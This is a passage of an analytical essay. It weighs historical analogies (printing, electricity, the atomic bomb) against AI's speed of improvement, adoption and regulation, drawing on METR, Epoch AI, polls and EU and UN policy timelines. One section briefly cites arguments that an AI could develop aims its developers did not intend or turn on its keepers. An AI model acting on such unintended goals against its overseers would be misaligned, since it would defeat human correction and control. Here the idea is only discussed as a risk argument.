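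Dewar's paper includes some of the forgotten cases. A footnote mentions radio in the mid-1920s, when anyone could buy a transmitter, and citizens' band radio in the 1970s, which let strangers talk to one another. Both let many people reach many others, but neither got far enough to change much. Dewar also points out that the Chinese had movable type by 1045 and the Koreans had metal type in the thirteenth century, and that neither country went through anything like the Reformation. He attributes this partly to the thousands of characters in written Chinese and to Korean scholars' loyalty to them. That may well be right, but it means the effects of printing depended on where it arrived, so we cannot predict from the European case alone what a new medium will do.

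Historians also disagree about the past more than people who draw lessons from it tend to assume. Dewar relied heavily on Elizabeth Eisenstein's history of printing, and acknowledged that her views on the Renaissance and the Scientific Revolution were controversial. One of his parallels rests on her claim that printing gave readers identical copies, which Adrian Johns attacked in the year Dewar's paper appeared. If Johns is right that printers and scholars had to build readers' trust in books, the lesson for the internet would have been to create institutions that people could trust, rather than to leave it alone.

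### Analogies in the debate over AI risk

Many comparisons in arguments about the dangers of AI are not based on history. The computer scientist Stuart Russell has said that building superhuman AI is a bit like inviting a superior alien species to be our slaves. Ajeya Cotra, who researches AI risk, repeated a comparison with people who raise a lion cub or baby chimpanzee that may be charming when young but tear their faces off when it grows up. A critic of such comparisons asked why the animal was a chimpanzee rather than a golden retriever, which people also raise from infancy.

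The objection is that listeners take an illustration of what *could* happen as evidence of what probably will. The chimpanzee example shows that a creature can turn on its keepers however carefully they raise it, but not how likely AI is to do so. Nate Soares, another writer on AI risk, uses human evolution in a similar way. Natural selection favoured ancestors who passed on their genes, yet people do not try to have as many descendants as possible, so an AI may also end up with aims its developers did not intend. Someone who expects a better result can point to how children learn during their lifetimes. Both comparisons have some basis, and the choice between them largely decides the conclusion. The critic would therefore drop most analogies and argue directly from how developers train, test and select their models.

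This is good advice where direct evidence exists, but without it, the alternative to analogy also rests on assumptions. The same critic expected AI to fit into human society gradually, under growing oversight, and described this as a simple extension of current trends. A reader replied that somebody still has to choose which trend to extend and whether to extend it in a straight line, and that an analogy at least makes its assumption explicit.

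Historical analogies have an advantage over analogies to chimpanzees or aliens because anyone can check them against what happened and object. Qadri and colleagues' method of naming the exact property that two technologies share makes it easier to spot a case chosen for convenience. Hatz's review of nuclear analogies found them useful for raising questions even when they fail as forecasts.

### Disagreements about the history of technology

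Mark Fisher and John Severini, political scientists at Georgetown University, think that history is central to the argument over AI even when nobody mentions it. In *Making AI Inevitable* (2025), they look at the dispute over whether artificial general intelligence would transform society at all, which has to come before any dispute over whether the transformation would be good. They call the two camps transformationalists and skeptics. Each camp has strong and weak versions, depending on how much certainty its members claim.

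In their account, the camps disagree mainly about whether intelligence can exist outside a living brain, over what period people can sensibly predict technology, and what shape technological progress takes in the long run. Knowing how a language model works does not settle these questions. The AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton has attributed the gap between optimists and pessimists to temperament, and some of his own worry to being "mildly depressed".

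They trace the transformationalist view back to the historian Henry Adams. In 1904 Adams noticed that coal output kept doubling at a steady rate and proposed a general law of acceleration. He later extended it to human thought and calculated that progress would become "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest. The inventor Ray Kurzweil makes a more careful version of the argument, in which each technology improves quickly and then levels off, but a new one takes over each time, so overall progress keeps accelerating until people and machines merge in the 2040s. The philosopher Nick Bostrom makes a weaker claim, that such a future is likely if current trends continue and superintelligence is technically possible.

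Adams's mistake is a useful warning because he had a century of figures and a clear trend, not just a single case, and was still wrong about how far the trend would go. Kurzweil's argument depends on a similar extrapolation, though he has far more data on computing.

Fisher and Severini conclude that public debate should include experts other than those who build AI models, because building a model does not qualify anyone to judge long-term change. They also warn that believing in transformation can help bring it about, because people who expect it will compete to get there first. Both points are fair, but Fisher and Severini go too far when they describe the dispute as philosophical rather than material. Models have solved mathematical problems that people had failed to solve for decades, which makes it harder to argue that intelligence needs a living brain. Such results are weaker evidence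 of how quickly the rest of society will change, and history is still most useful for that question.

### Whether "AI is different" is an answer

People can always dismiss an unwelcome precedent by saying that AI is different. An exchange in 2025 and 2026 was about whether that reply is legitimate. It grew out of a debate over the view of the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor that AI is a normal technology and will spread about as slowly as earlier ones. *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, by the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, replied that AI would begin to improve itself in a loop in the next two to ten years, and that the resulting models would make Narayanan and Kapoor's estimates of what AI can't do irrelevant.

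AI Policy Takes' *But AI is different* objects to this style of reply in general. If somebody argues that societies could control AI because they have controlled coerced populations for thousands of years, the reply is that a superintelligence would be far more capable and more alien than any slave. According to the essay, people who reply this way place the future system outside every past sample, assume that enough intelligence removes any obstacle, and describe the system so loosely that it can differ from the precedent wherever their argument requires. No present-day observation can count against such a premise. According to the essay, this is why well-informed people who share the same facts put the risk of catastrophe anywhere from 1% to 50%.

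It also argues that predictions from theory have a bad record. It quotes the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who describes how the factions of the Russian Revolution argued over the working class, the people and the laws of development. None of them foresaw the questions that economists now think matter most for growth, such as how a society uses knowledge scattered among millions of people. Patel wonders whether people who debate AI are also asking the wrong questions. The forecasting experiments give some support to the claim that theory predicts poorly, since Green found that game theorists, despite their well-developed theory of conflict, were right only about a third of the time.

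The essay also argues that nobody should expect much from armchair predictions about an unprecedented machine, since historians still cannot agree on what ended slavery, even with full archives. This argument weakens reasoning from history at least as much, because a forecaster does not know which feature of the past to carry over to AI if historians cannot agree on why something happened.

A reader of the essay gave what seems the most sensible reply, that past technologies are a good guide to how fast people and firms will adopt AI but a poor guide to whether AI could do all the mental work people now do. Electricity and television had no means of doing that work, whereas a model that writes and reasons has at least a plausible one.

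Saying that AI is different is a fair answer to a historical analogy if the speaker names the difference, explains why it affects the conclusion, and says what evidence would show that the difference doesn't exist. The claim that AI will soon improve itself can meet that standard, because researchers can measure how much faster developers work with AI's help. The claim that a sufficiently intelligent system will find a way around any obstacle fails the last condition, because no failure by an existing system would count as evidence against it.

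## How fast AI is spreading compared with earlier technologies

People who say that AI is moving faster than earlier technologies may mean that the models are improving faster, people have started using them faster, or work is changing faster. The evidence is strong for the first two but harder to find for the third. Official productivity figures show no clear effect from AI yet, and electricity took about forty years to transform American factories.

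### How fast the models improve

Developers compare AI models using benchmarks, which are sets of questions or tasks that a computer can usually grade. Epoch AI, an American research group, combines the results of many benchmarks into a single scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index, and Anthropic keeps its own version. From August to October 2026, staff of METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, worked inside Anthropic and studied how fast its models' scores were rising. They had access to models the company had not released.

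METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that Anthropic's models are improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025. Benchmark scores rose 1.9 times as fast, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* The AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt had forecast a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

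Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's warning that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the recent speed-up look bigger than it was. METR's estimate of the speed-up fell to 1.4 when it included models from all developers, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR offers two possible explanations for the difference: Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, because it said the evidence could help other developers, so outsiders have to rely more on METR's judgement.

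METR guesses that AI itself accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. It is confident that faster growth in computing power does not explain the acceleration, but much less confident about the 80% figure. In informal polls, Anthropic employees said that the best internal model made them about 12 times as productive, which METR treated as very weak evidence. People are poor judges of how much AI speeds up their work. In a 2025 METR trial, experienced programmers believed that AI had made them 20% faster when it had made them 19% slower. Models have improved enormously since then, but there is no reason to think that people have become better at judging their own productivity.

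In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, reports another measure, the error the company's models make when predicting text or code they have not seen before. The error was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, the model behind the first version of ChatGPT, and 0.91 for GPT-4. It has now fallen below 0.8. Pachocki prefers this measure because benchmarks become too easy as models improve. Most of the tests used for GPT-2 and GPT-3 were too easy by the time of GPT-4. But the error does not show what a model can do, and Pachocki admits that nobody could have known in advance which abilities would appear at which level of error.

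OpenAI's error also fell much faster in 2026, but the company's explanation differs from METR's account of Anthropic. According to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*, OpenAI mainly credits long-term research and investment in computing power, and only partly credits automation. Either the causes differed between the two companies, or at least one explanation is wrong.

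### The price of a given performance

A technology can also improve by getting cheaper. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, Roodman and Bye (2026) calculated the lowest cost of reaching a given benchmark score at different dates and found that it has fallen about 13-fold a year. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 could score 75% on a test of PhD-level science for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, another OpenAI model matched that score for 0.04 cents a question.

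Pplware's *Nem a eletricidade, nem as baterias* lists the yearly price falls that Epoch AI used for comparison. The last column of the table gives the time the price took to halve, calculated from those falls.

| Technology | Period | Yearly fall in price | Time for the price to halve |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI, for a given benchmark score | since 2023 | 13-fold | about 3 months |
| DNA sequencing | 2001–2025 | 1.84-fold | about 14 months |
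| Computing | 1940–2001 | 1.51-fold | about 20 months |
| Lithium-ion batteries | 1991–2024 | 1.16-fold | about 5 years |
| Household electricity in the US | 1892–1973 | 1.05-fold | about 14 years |

This comparison somewhat favors AI because it sets AI's first few years against eight decades of electricity, and prices may fall fastest when a technology is new. In Epoch AI's own data, the price of a given level of performance falls 75-fold a year just after a model first reaches it, but only 4.7-fold a year two years later. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) also found a slower decline, of 5- to 10-fold a year. Even a 5-fold annual fall would halve the price about every five months, which is still much faster than for DNA sequencing.

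Commenters on the Epoch AI article raised two better objections. One was that investors let AI companies run large losses, so part of the fall in price may be a subsidy. The other was that businesses pay for finished, checked work, and the cost of that work, including failed attempts and the person who signs it off, is probably falling much more slowly.

### Benchmarks and real work

Benchmarks favour tasks that a computer can mark, and most jobs include many tasks that it can't. In November 2026 Epoch AI gave six models, including the two at the top of its index, tasks from its own work. None met the standard it expects of its employees, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. In an earlier round, the models handled well-defined tasks reliably but failed at the open-ended parts, according to Epoch AI's *AI adoption and use*. METR's *Notes* describe a similar gap in programming. In a March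 2026 study, the people who maintain software projects would have rejected roughly half of the AI-written changes that had passed the automated tests.

METR charts the longest task AI can complete with a given reliability, measured by how long the task would take a person, and some forecasters extend that chart. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Ramez Naam compares their forecasts with figures that OpenAI and Google have released about their own staff's use of AI. Between June and October 2026, the length of the real tasks that OpenAI's AI could complete 80% of the time grew far more slowly than the forecasts implied. Naam had little comparable data from Anthropic, where METR found a speed-up, so his findings don't directly contradict METR's. Together, they suggest that doubling the rate of progress on benchmarks does not double the rate at which AI becomes useful.

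### How fast people started using AI

The best comparison of AI with the personal computer and the internet comes from the economists Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming, who asked working-age Americans whether they used generative AI at work or at home. In August 2024, two years after the first mass-market product, about 40% did. About 20% of people used the internet after two years, and about 20% used a personal computer three years after IBM launched its model in 1981. In August 2025, about 55% of working-age Americans used generative AI.

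The only adoption figures for electricity and the telephone are for households. Epoch AI's *After the ChatGPT Moment* shows that electricity took around forty years to reach 70% of American homes and the telephone took around sixty.

| Technology | What the figure counts | Time taken | Share reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| Telephone | US households with one | about 60 years | 70% |
| Electricity | US households connected | about 40 years | 70% |
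| Personal computer | individuals using it at home or work | 3 years | 20% |
| Internet | individuals using it at home or work | 2 years | 20% |
| Generative AI | individuals using it at home or work | 2 years | 40% |
| ChatGPT | Americans using it every week | about 2½ years | 30% |

Later technologies have generally spread faster than earlier ones. Epoch AI fitted a line to this trend and extended it to 2022, estimating that a new technology would take about eight years to reach 10% of people and ten and a half to reach 30%. ChatGPT reached 10% in just under two years and 30% about six months later, counting only weekly users. Epoch AI acknowledges that its trend line is flawed because it includes only technologies that eventually reached 70% of households, which leaves out those that failed. People who reason from the printing press make a similar mistake when they leave out technologies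 such as citizens' band radio.

The starting date is also debatable. Researchers had been building language models for decades, and OpenAI's GPT-3 came out in 2020. Epoch AI argues that counting from GPT-3 would add only about two years and still leave AI ahead of the trend.

AI spread so quickly largely because it required no new equipment in the home. A household needed a wire run to it before it could have a telephone, and a personal computer in 1984 cost a large part of a year's wages for many people. Anyone with a smartphone could try ChatGPT for free within minutes. Narayanan and Kapoor, computer scientists who regard AI as a normal technology, cite this difference in access as an objection to comparing AI with PCs. It is a good objection to the idea that people want AI more than they wanted computers, but not to the claim that AI reached them sooner.

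The share of American households online grew faster than Dewar forecast, from 18% to over 40% in three years. ChatGPT use grew at about the same pace. According to Pew Research Center's *Appendix* (2026), 18% of American adults had used ChatGPT in 2023, and 44% used it in February 2026. The comparison is rough, because one series counts households and the other individuals, and because Pew changed its question in 2026. ChatGPT is also only one product, and 49% of adults used some chatbot by February 2026. But the similar pace suggests that AI gained much of its lead over the internet at the very beginning, when people could try it without buying anything.

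ChatGPT still has more room to grow among older people. Between 2025 and 2026, the share of people aged 18 to 29 who use it rose only from 58% to 61%. The share rose from 41% to 55% among people aged 30 to 49, and nearly doubled, from 10% to 19%, among those over 65.

### Trying a chatbot and using it every day

Polls of chatbot use can disagree even when they take place within a few weeks of each other.

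| Poll | Date | Who counts | Share of US adults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI and Ipsos | March 2026 | People who used AI on at least 6 days a week | 8% |
| Pew Research Center | February 2026 | People who say they use chatbots daily | 24% |
| Pew Research Center | February 2026 | People who use chatbots at all | 49% |
| SSRS | February 2026 | People who use a chatbot every week | 52% |
| SSRS | May 2026 | People who use a chatbot every week | 65% |
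| Epoch AI and Ipsos | August 2026 | People who used AI on at least 6 days a week | 19% |

The February figures on AI use are inconsistent. SSRS's *Weekly AI Usage Up 36 Million Americans in Three Months* (2026) reports a larger share of people using AI weekly than Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) reports using chatbots at all. Three times as many people said they used chatbots daily in Pew's survey as said they used AI on six days a week in Epoch AI's. These differences may come partly from how the pollsters found their respondents and partly from the questions. People asked on how many days they used AI have to remember a particular week, while people asked how often they use it in general may describe a habit.

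It is safest to compare results only within the same poll. Edelman's *Near-daily AI use among US adults has more than doubled* reports that near-daily use rose from 8% to 19% in under six months, which is the best sign that people who had already tried AI are now relying on it. Later results may not be comparable. Epoch AI's *Polling on AI usage* (2026) notes that the October questions ask about slightly different things, which may affect the answers.

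How widespread AI appears depends on how use is defined, and the loosest definitions give the highest figures. USAFacts' *How many Americans are using AI* reports that over half of adults in June 2025 said somebody in their household had used AI at least once in the previous two months. This is the closest match to the household figures for electricity, but families with electric light used it every evening. A Gallup survey in the autumn of 2025 found that nearly half of employees used AI at work at least a few times a year and 12% used it daily, according to The Independent's *Americans are embracing AI in the workplace at remarkable speed*.

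### Why factories took forty years to change

In *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990), the economic historian Paul David explained why computers had done so little for productivity by arguing that electricity had been just as slow. The first public power stations in London and New York opened in 1882, but electric motors supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in American factories in 1899 and did not supply half until about 1920.

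Factories had electric motors before they learned to use them well. A factory in the 1880s had one large steam engine that turned long shafts under the ceiling, and leather belts carried the power down to each machine. Owners who went electric usually replaced the steam engine with one big motor and kept the shafts and belts, which saved some fuel but changed little else. The large gains came when engineers gave each machine its own small motor. Managers could then place machines in the order of the work, stop one without stopping the rest, and use light single-storey buildings that no longer had to hold up heavy shafts.

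Getting the full benefit of electric motors meant building a different kind of factory, and few owners would scrap a working one to do it. Architects, engineers and managers also had to learn to design and run the new factories. Manufacturing productivity did not surge until the 1920s, and David credits the spread of motors with about half of the acceleration. Early printers had a similar problem, since they could make books decades before they had a reliable way to sell them.

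The economists Diego Comin and Bart Hobijn studied 15 technologies in 166 countries over about two centuries and found in 2010 that countries adopted a technology 45 years after its invention on average, with newer technologies arriving sooner. In later work with Martí Mestieri, Comin found that the gap between rich and poor countries in when a technology arrives has narrowed, but the gap in how much people use it has widened. AI seems likely to continue the first trend, since chatbots reached most countries almost at once. If it also continues the second, knowing how many people have tried AI will not help much in identifying which countries gain from it.

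### What AI has changed at work so far

Programming is the best place to look for deeper effects because programmers adopted AI early and leave detailed records. Demirer, Musolff and Yang, whose study MIT Sloan described in September 2026, found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%. Downloads of the software did not rise to match.

One would expect a gap like this if AI speeds up only one part of the job. Suppose that writing code is 36% of the work of releasing a program, and that AI makes it 2.8 times as fast. Coding then takes 13% of the original total time, the other work still takes 64%, and the programmer can release about 1.3 times as many programs. These proportions are invented to fit the result, and real programmers do not work in such a fixed sequence, but the example shows why a large gain in one task can produce a small gain overall.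 The factory owners David described had the same problem when they installed electric motors but kept their old belts.

The same limit makes it hard to interpret Anthropic's report that its staff each merge eight times as much code a day as before AI. In *Because 8 ≈ e², Anthropic's researcher uplift is plausibly >2x*, Thomas Kwa of METR argues from standard economic assumptions that coding agents alone more than double what an Anthropic researcher can do. Others at METR disagree. A reader of the post pointed out that if programmers spent half their time on other essential work, faster coding could at most double their useful output. By that reasoning, the extra code must include a lot that people would not have bothered to write before. In a survey of 349 technical workers, described in METR's *Featured Research*, the median worker reported a smaller gain, saying AI had made their work 1.4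 to 2 times as valuable. METR doubts that the gain was that large.

Hours of use are a better guide to AI's effect on the whole economy than numbers of users. Bick, Blandin and Deming estimated that workers used generative AI for between 0.5% and 3.5% of their working hours in August 2024. A year later their estimate was 5.7%, and workers reported that AI saved them about 1.6% of all working hours. Provided that workers spent the saved time on more work, this would have added around half a percentage point a year to productivity growth over the three years since ChatGPT appeared.

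An effect that small is hard to see in productivity statistics. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics reported that output per hour in nonfarm businesses was 2.1% higher in the third quarter of 2026 than a year earlier, which is about the average since the Second World War and at the low end of the range for the past two years. That growth is equally consistent with AI adding half a percentage point to a weak underlying trend and with AI adding nothing. If AI follows the timetable of electricity, it is now where electricity was in 1886, when nobody could have learned much about electricity's effect from factory statistics.

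Customer spending, another measure of depth, has grown much faster. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, calculates that the revenue of the leading developers, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of 8-fold in early 2026. By October 2026, Anthropic's annualized revenue was $65 billion and OpenAI's was $40 billion, according to *The Epoch Brief* (Stewart, 2026). Even if all of this revenue came from American customers, it would equal about a third of 1% of US output.

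### Is AI a normal technology?

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI may eventually matter as much as electricity, but argue that its effects will also take decades to arrive. Researchers must invent a method, companies must turn it into products, people must start using the products, and organisations must reorganise around them. Each stage has its own speed limit, so even very fast progress in AI research would not bring the effects forward much.

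AI products develop more slowly when their mistakes can do serious harm. DeepMind's AlphaZero learned within a few hours to play chess better than any person by playing against itself. Self-driving cars improve in a similar loop, in which better cars collect better data, but each round must take place on real roads, and the process has taken more than two decades.

Caution limits the use of AI. Narayanan and Kapoor examined about 50 kinds of software that predict how people will behave or fare, such as tools for assessing criminals or insurance risks. Most still used decades-old statistical methods. The American company Epic sold hospitals a tool to detect sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. The tool did well in the company's own tests, but in hospitals it missed two-thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms. The number of AI papers doubles in less than two years, but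 Narayanan and Kapoor say that researchers tend to crowd around popular ideas, and they expect automation of research to increase gradually.

The AI Futures Project replied that these examples involve the wrong kind of AI and the wrong kind of user. A hospital spends months deciding whether to buy a sepsis tool, but a doctor can type a treatment plan into ChatGPT without asking anybody. The group cites a study in which 76% of doctors used it for clinical decisions. Because chatbots are so general, they spread without the institution's consent, as fast as the least cautious users adopt them. Patients can also bypass the hospital, and Pew found that 20% of American adults had used chatbots for medical advice.

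The group also argues that slow adoption by most businesses hardly matters to its forecast, because the users it cares about are AI companies, governments and armed forces. It says AI companies face few regulations and already know how to use the technology, so they can use each new model to build the next one. It rejects the idea of a fixed limit on how quickly machines can learn from experience, since a teenager learns to drive in a few months of practice. It also points out that progress can be gradual and still very steep, like the slope of Mount Everest, where every millimetre is only slightly higher than the last.

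The doctors' use of chatbots is weaker evidence than it first appears. Asking a chatbot to look for errors in a treatment plan is probably valuable, but the doctor still decides and the hospital still works as it did, much like a factory that attached an electric motor to its old shafts. The reply shows that first use can be very fast, which Narayanan and Kapoor mostly accept, but it doesn't refute their claim about reorganisation.

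The evidence from 2026 favours Narayanan and Kapoor on that claim. Programmers are producing far more code but only somewhat more software, the models with the best benchmark scores fail the standard Epoch AI sets for its own staff, and productivity is growing at its usual rate. The strongest evidence for the AI Futures Project comes from inside the AI companies. METR estimates that Anthropic's progress has doubled, mostly because of AI. That is roughly what the AI Futures Project predicted, and Mowshowitz calculates that it is several months ahead of the project's published scenario. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at customer prices, has recently been doubling about every month.

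The two sides disagree less about how AI is used now than about what will follow. METR found that Anthropic's researchers mostly use AI as an assistant and that AI does little research entirely by itself, which fits Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction of gradual automation. But an assistant that doubles the rate of progress could help to build a better assistant. It is unclear whether each round will speed up the next by as much. METR saw no major obstacle in the next 12 months, but said its view had changed several times during the study and it had little confidence in this conclusion.

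Direct tests of whether AI can do AI research have so far given modest results. METR used a public contest in which volunteers compete to train a small language model as quickly as possible. Since May 2024, the volunteers have cut the training time from about 45 minutes to under two. METR gave six models up to $10,000 each to improve on a recent record, according to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*. The best two improved it by about 1% and 1.5%, whereas human contributors spend time worth roughly $2,500 for each 1%. Stronger models have come out since, but Stewart reports that Epoch AI more recently tested whether AI can automate such research and also concluded "not yet".

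The models behind METR's estimate also show how far adoption can lag behind development. According to The Indian Express, three of Anthropic's internal models finished training in July, August to September, and September to October 2026. When METR published its report in November, Anthropic had released none of them, so no outside business could have started reorganising its work around them.

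## Whether institutions can deliberate as fast as AI is deployed

If AI takes decades to reorganise the economy, as electricity did, governments should have plenty of time to decide how to regulate it, but many people in government think they have very little. In July 2026 the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, told a conference in Geneva that companies were deploying AI faster than anyone could keep up with, including the people building it. He called this an experiment on societies "without a plan and without consent", according to the United Nations' *Secretary-General, at First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence, Stresses Safety*.

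The argument behind such complaints usually goes like this:

1. Companies need only months to deploy a new AI system.
2. Legislatures, courts, agencies and international bodies need years to reach a binding decision about it.
3. The longer people use a technology, the harder it is to change.
4. So companies and users make the important choices by default, before any public institution has decided.

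The conclusion follows only for choices that fit all three premises. A government loses little by waiting if it can easily undo the choice, and it doesn't have to wait if it can act within days.

### Ogburn, Collingridge and Marchant

The American sociologist William Ogburn called the basic problem cultural lag in *Social Change* (1922). He argued that material things, such as machines and factories, usually change before the customs and laws by which people adapt to them, and that the old laws remain in place for years after they have stopped fitting.

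Ogburn's main example was industrial accidents in the United States. Under the common law, an injured worker had to sue and prove the employer's negligence, and the employer could escape liability by showing that another worker had caused the accident. This did little harm when most people worked with simple tools. He estimated that by 1850–1870 railways, mines and factories were injuring enough people to need a different system, in which employers paid for injuries whoever was at fault. But no general state law of this kind was in force before 1910, and most industrial states had one by the end of 1915, a lag of about half a century. If accident rates were steady, some 300,000 men died in industrial accidents in the last forty years of that lag.

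Ogburn could date the new laws exactly, but not the moment when the country began to need them, because industry had grown gradually. *Theoretical inertia in American sociology*, a thesis on the reception of his idea, explains that critics thought it subjective, and that it let social scientists take political sides while appearing only to measure something. Anyone who says AI law is late faces the same difficulty, because they must first decide which law the country should already have.

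Ogburn's examples suggest that lawmakers should act sooner. The British academic David Collingridge argued in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) that acting early is difficult too. He wrote that "When change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen" (quoted in Edge's *What Is Your Favorite Deep, Elegant, or Beautiful Explanation?*, 2012). By the time people discover a technology's harm, the economy may depend on it. Collingridge called this the "dilemma of control", according to the technology policy blog Technology Liberation Front (2018). The law review article *Social Control of Technological Risks* explains that early knowledge is poor because new technologies keep changing, and their effects show only once companies have scaled them up and people have built them into their lives.

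Collingridge's remedy was to prefer technologies and decisions that people can correct cheaply later. The remedy gets less attention than the dilemma, but Genus and Stirling return to it in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* when they consider how to make innovators accountable.

Writing about the pacing problem in 2011, the American law professor Gary Marchant argued that technology was speeding up while the law was, if anything, slowing down, because legislatures were deadlocked, agencies had become rigid and court cases dragged on. As a result, some technologies had outdated rules and others had none. One of his examples is a case at the European Court of Human Rights, brought by people who feared that the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, would set off a runaway reaction. The court refused to delay the start-up, and its spokesperson said that a decision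 on the merits could take several years.

### How long earlier decisions took

The table measures the delay for three technologies, from first use to the first binding rule and then to a lasting settlement.

| Technology | First use | First binding rule | Delay | Lasting settlement | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Printing in Europe | 1454, indulgences printed at Mainz | 1487, Innocent VIII's bull on approval of books | 33 years | 1555, Peace of Augsburg | 101 years |
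| Atomic bomb | July 1945, Trinity test | August 1946, US Atomic Energy Act | 1 year | 1970, Non-Proliferation Treaty in force | 25 years |
| Generative AI | November 2022, ChatGPT | August 2023, Chinese rules on generative AI services | 9 months | None by December 2026 | More than 4 years |

Every date is open to argument. The first rule on printing could be Sixtus IV's 1479 grant to the University of Cologne rather than the bull of 1487. The Peace of Augsburg counts as a settlement because it decided, in practice, what printers in each German territory could safely publish, and it held until war broke out in 1618. The Atomic Energy Act put American bombs and bomb material under a civilian commission. It bound only the United States, but no other country had a bomb then. The Non-Proliferation Treaty has lasted, though India, Pakistan and Israel never joined and North Korea left.

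China's rules of August 2023 made companies that offer generative AI to the public responsible for its output. An earlier Chinese regulation covered synthetic text, images and video. It was dated 25 November 2022, five days before ChatGPT came out, and took effect in January 2023.

Other reasonable dates give very different delays.

| Technology | Change to the dates | New delay |
|---|---|---|
| Printing | Start from Luther's theses (1517), end at the Edict of Worms (1521) | 3½ years |
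| Printing | Start from Luther's theses, end at the Peace of Augsburg | 38 years |
| Printing | End at the Peace of Westphalia (1648) | 194 years |
| Atomic bomb | End at the first treaty to limit the nuclear powers' tests (1963) | 18 years |
| Atomic bomb | End when members made the Non-Proliferation Treaty permanent (1995) | 50 years |
| Generative AI | End at the EU's rules for general-purpose models (August 2025) | 2 years 8 months |
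| Generative AI | Start from GPT-3 (2020), end at the EU's rules | 5 years |

A writer can use the delay before a first rule to argue that institutions have become slower, by comparing the American law on the bomb with the EU's rules on AI, or faster, by comparing the bull of 1487 with the Chinese rules. That delay alone is therefore weak evidence of whether institutions are keeping up.

A more useful comparison is how far each technology had spread by the time governing bodies made rules for it. By 1487 more than a hundred European towns had presses. When Truman signed the Atomic Energy Act, the United States had a handful of bombs. By August 2023 nearly one in five American adults had used ChatGPT. The bomb is the only one of the three technologies that came under binding law before it spread, and the government that made the law already owned the bombs.

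By any of these dates, a lasting agreement between states took decades, and AI has had only four years. It is too soon to say that governments have failed to reach one, but the precedents give no reason to expect one soon.

### Rules that came late

The EU's AI Act is the best evidence for the argument that AI is deployed faster than institutions can deliberate. The European Commission, which drafts EU law, proposed it in April 2021, nineteen months before ChatGPT was released. The draft regulated AI according to its use, such as hiring or policing, and had few provisions for a model that people use for almost everything. Parliament and the member states had to add rules for general-purpose models while negotiating the rest.

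| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| April 2021 | Commission proposes the Act |
| August 2024 | Act enters into force |
| February 2025 | Bans on a few uses, such as social scoring, start to apply |
| August 2025 | Duties on developers of general-purpose models start to apply |
| November 2025 | Commission proposes to delay the rules for high-risk systems |
| June 2026 | Parliament and member states approve the delay |
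| August 2026 | Original start date for most high-risk rules |
| December 2027 | New date for stand-alone high-risk systems |
| August 2028 | New date for high-risk AI built into other products |

High-risk systems are those the Act regulates most heavily, including AI in critical infrastructure, education, employment and law enforcement. *EU adopts new AI rules, postpones high-risk obligations* (Pala, 2026) reports new dates under which the rules for stand-alone high-risk systems will start more than six and a half years after the Commission proposed them.

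The Commission blamed the delay on unfinished technical standards, which tell companies how to show that they comply. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, denied that the EU was backing down, according to TRT World's *EU delays rollout of high-risk AI regulations until end of 2027*. The lawyer Joerg Heidrich, quoted in The Decoder's *Europe's answer to AI regulation complexity*, agreed that companies could not in practice have met the original date. But large technology firms had also lobbied Brussels to ease the rules, and the American government had complained about them. Both explanations may be true, since companies that dislike a rule have no reason to help finish the standards quickly.

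The EU took more than three years to make its AI law, then about seven months to postpone the high-risk rules and write a new ban. The Brussels Times' *EU pushes back start date for high-risk AI rules in surprise deal* reports that the ban covers AI that generates sexual images of people without their consent and applies from December 2026. European lawmakers can therefore decide within a year when they agree on the harm and the rule is simple. The high-risk rules were slow because they were complicated and covered many industries at once.

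New York moved faster with a narrower law. Its legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, and the governor signed it that December. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), it requires frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. But the law doesn't take effect until 1 January 2027, four years after ChatGPT came out, and it mostly makes companies disclose what they do rather than restricting what they may release.

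International bodies are slower still. UN members agreed in September 2024 that they wanted an advisory scientific panel on AI and a yearly conference. The General Assembly set them up in August 2025, and the panel published its first preliminary report on 1 July 2026, nearly two years after the agreement, according to dpa-AFX's *UN Pushing For Global Consensus On Setting The Rules For AI* (2026). The panel warned that AI was outpacing scientific understanding and governments' ability to adapt, according to UNRIC's *From AI to ‘killer robots’* (2026).

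On 23 November 2026, at a summit in Bridgetown, Barbados, Guterres asked governments to agree a framework for managing AI's risks, develop it within a year and back it with independent oversight, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). The framework would include shared safety measures, common approaches to testing and basic transparency requirements. According to allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026), he told reporters that governments too often "are playing catch-up", and asked governments only to begin discussions for now.

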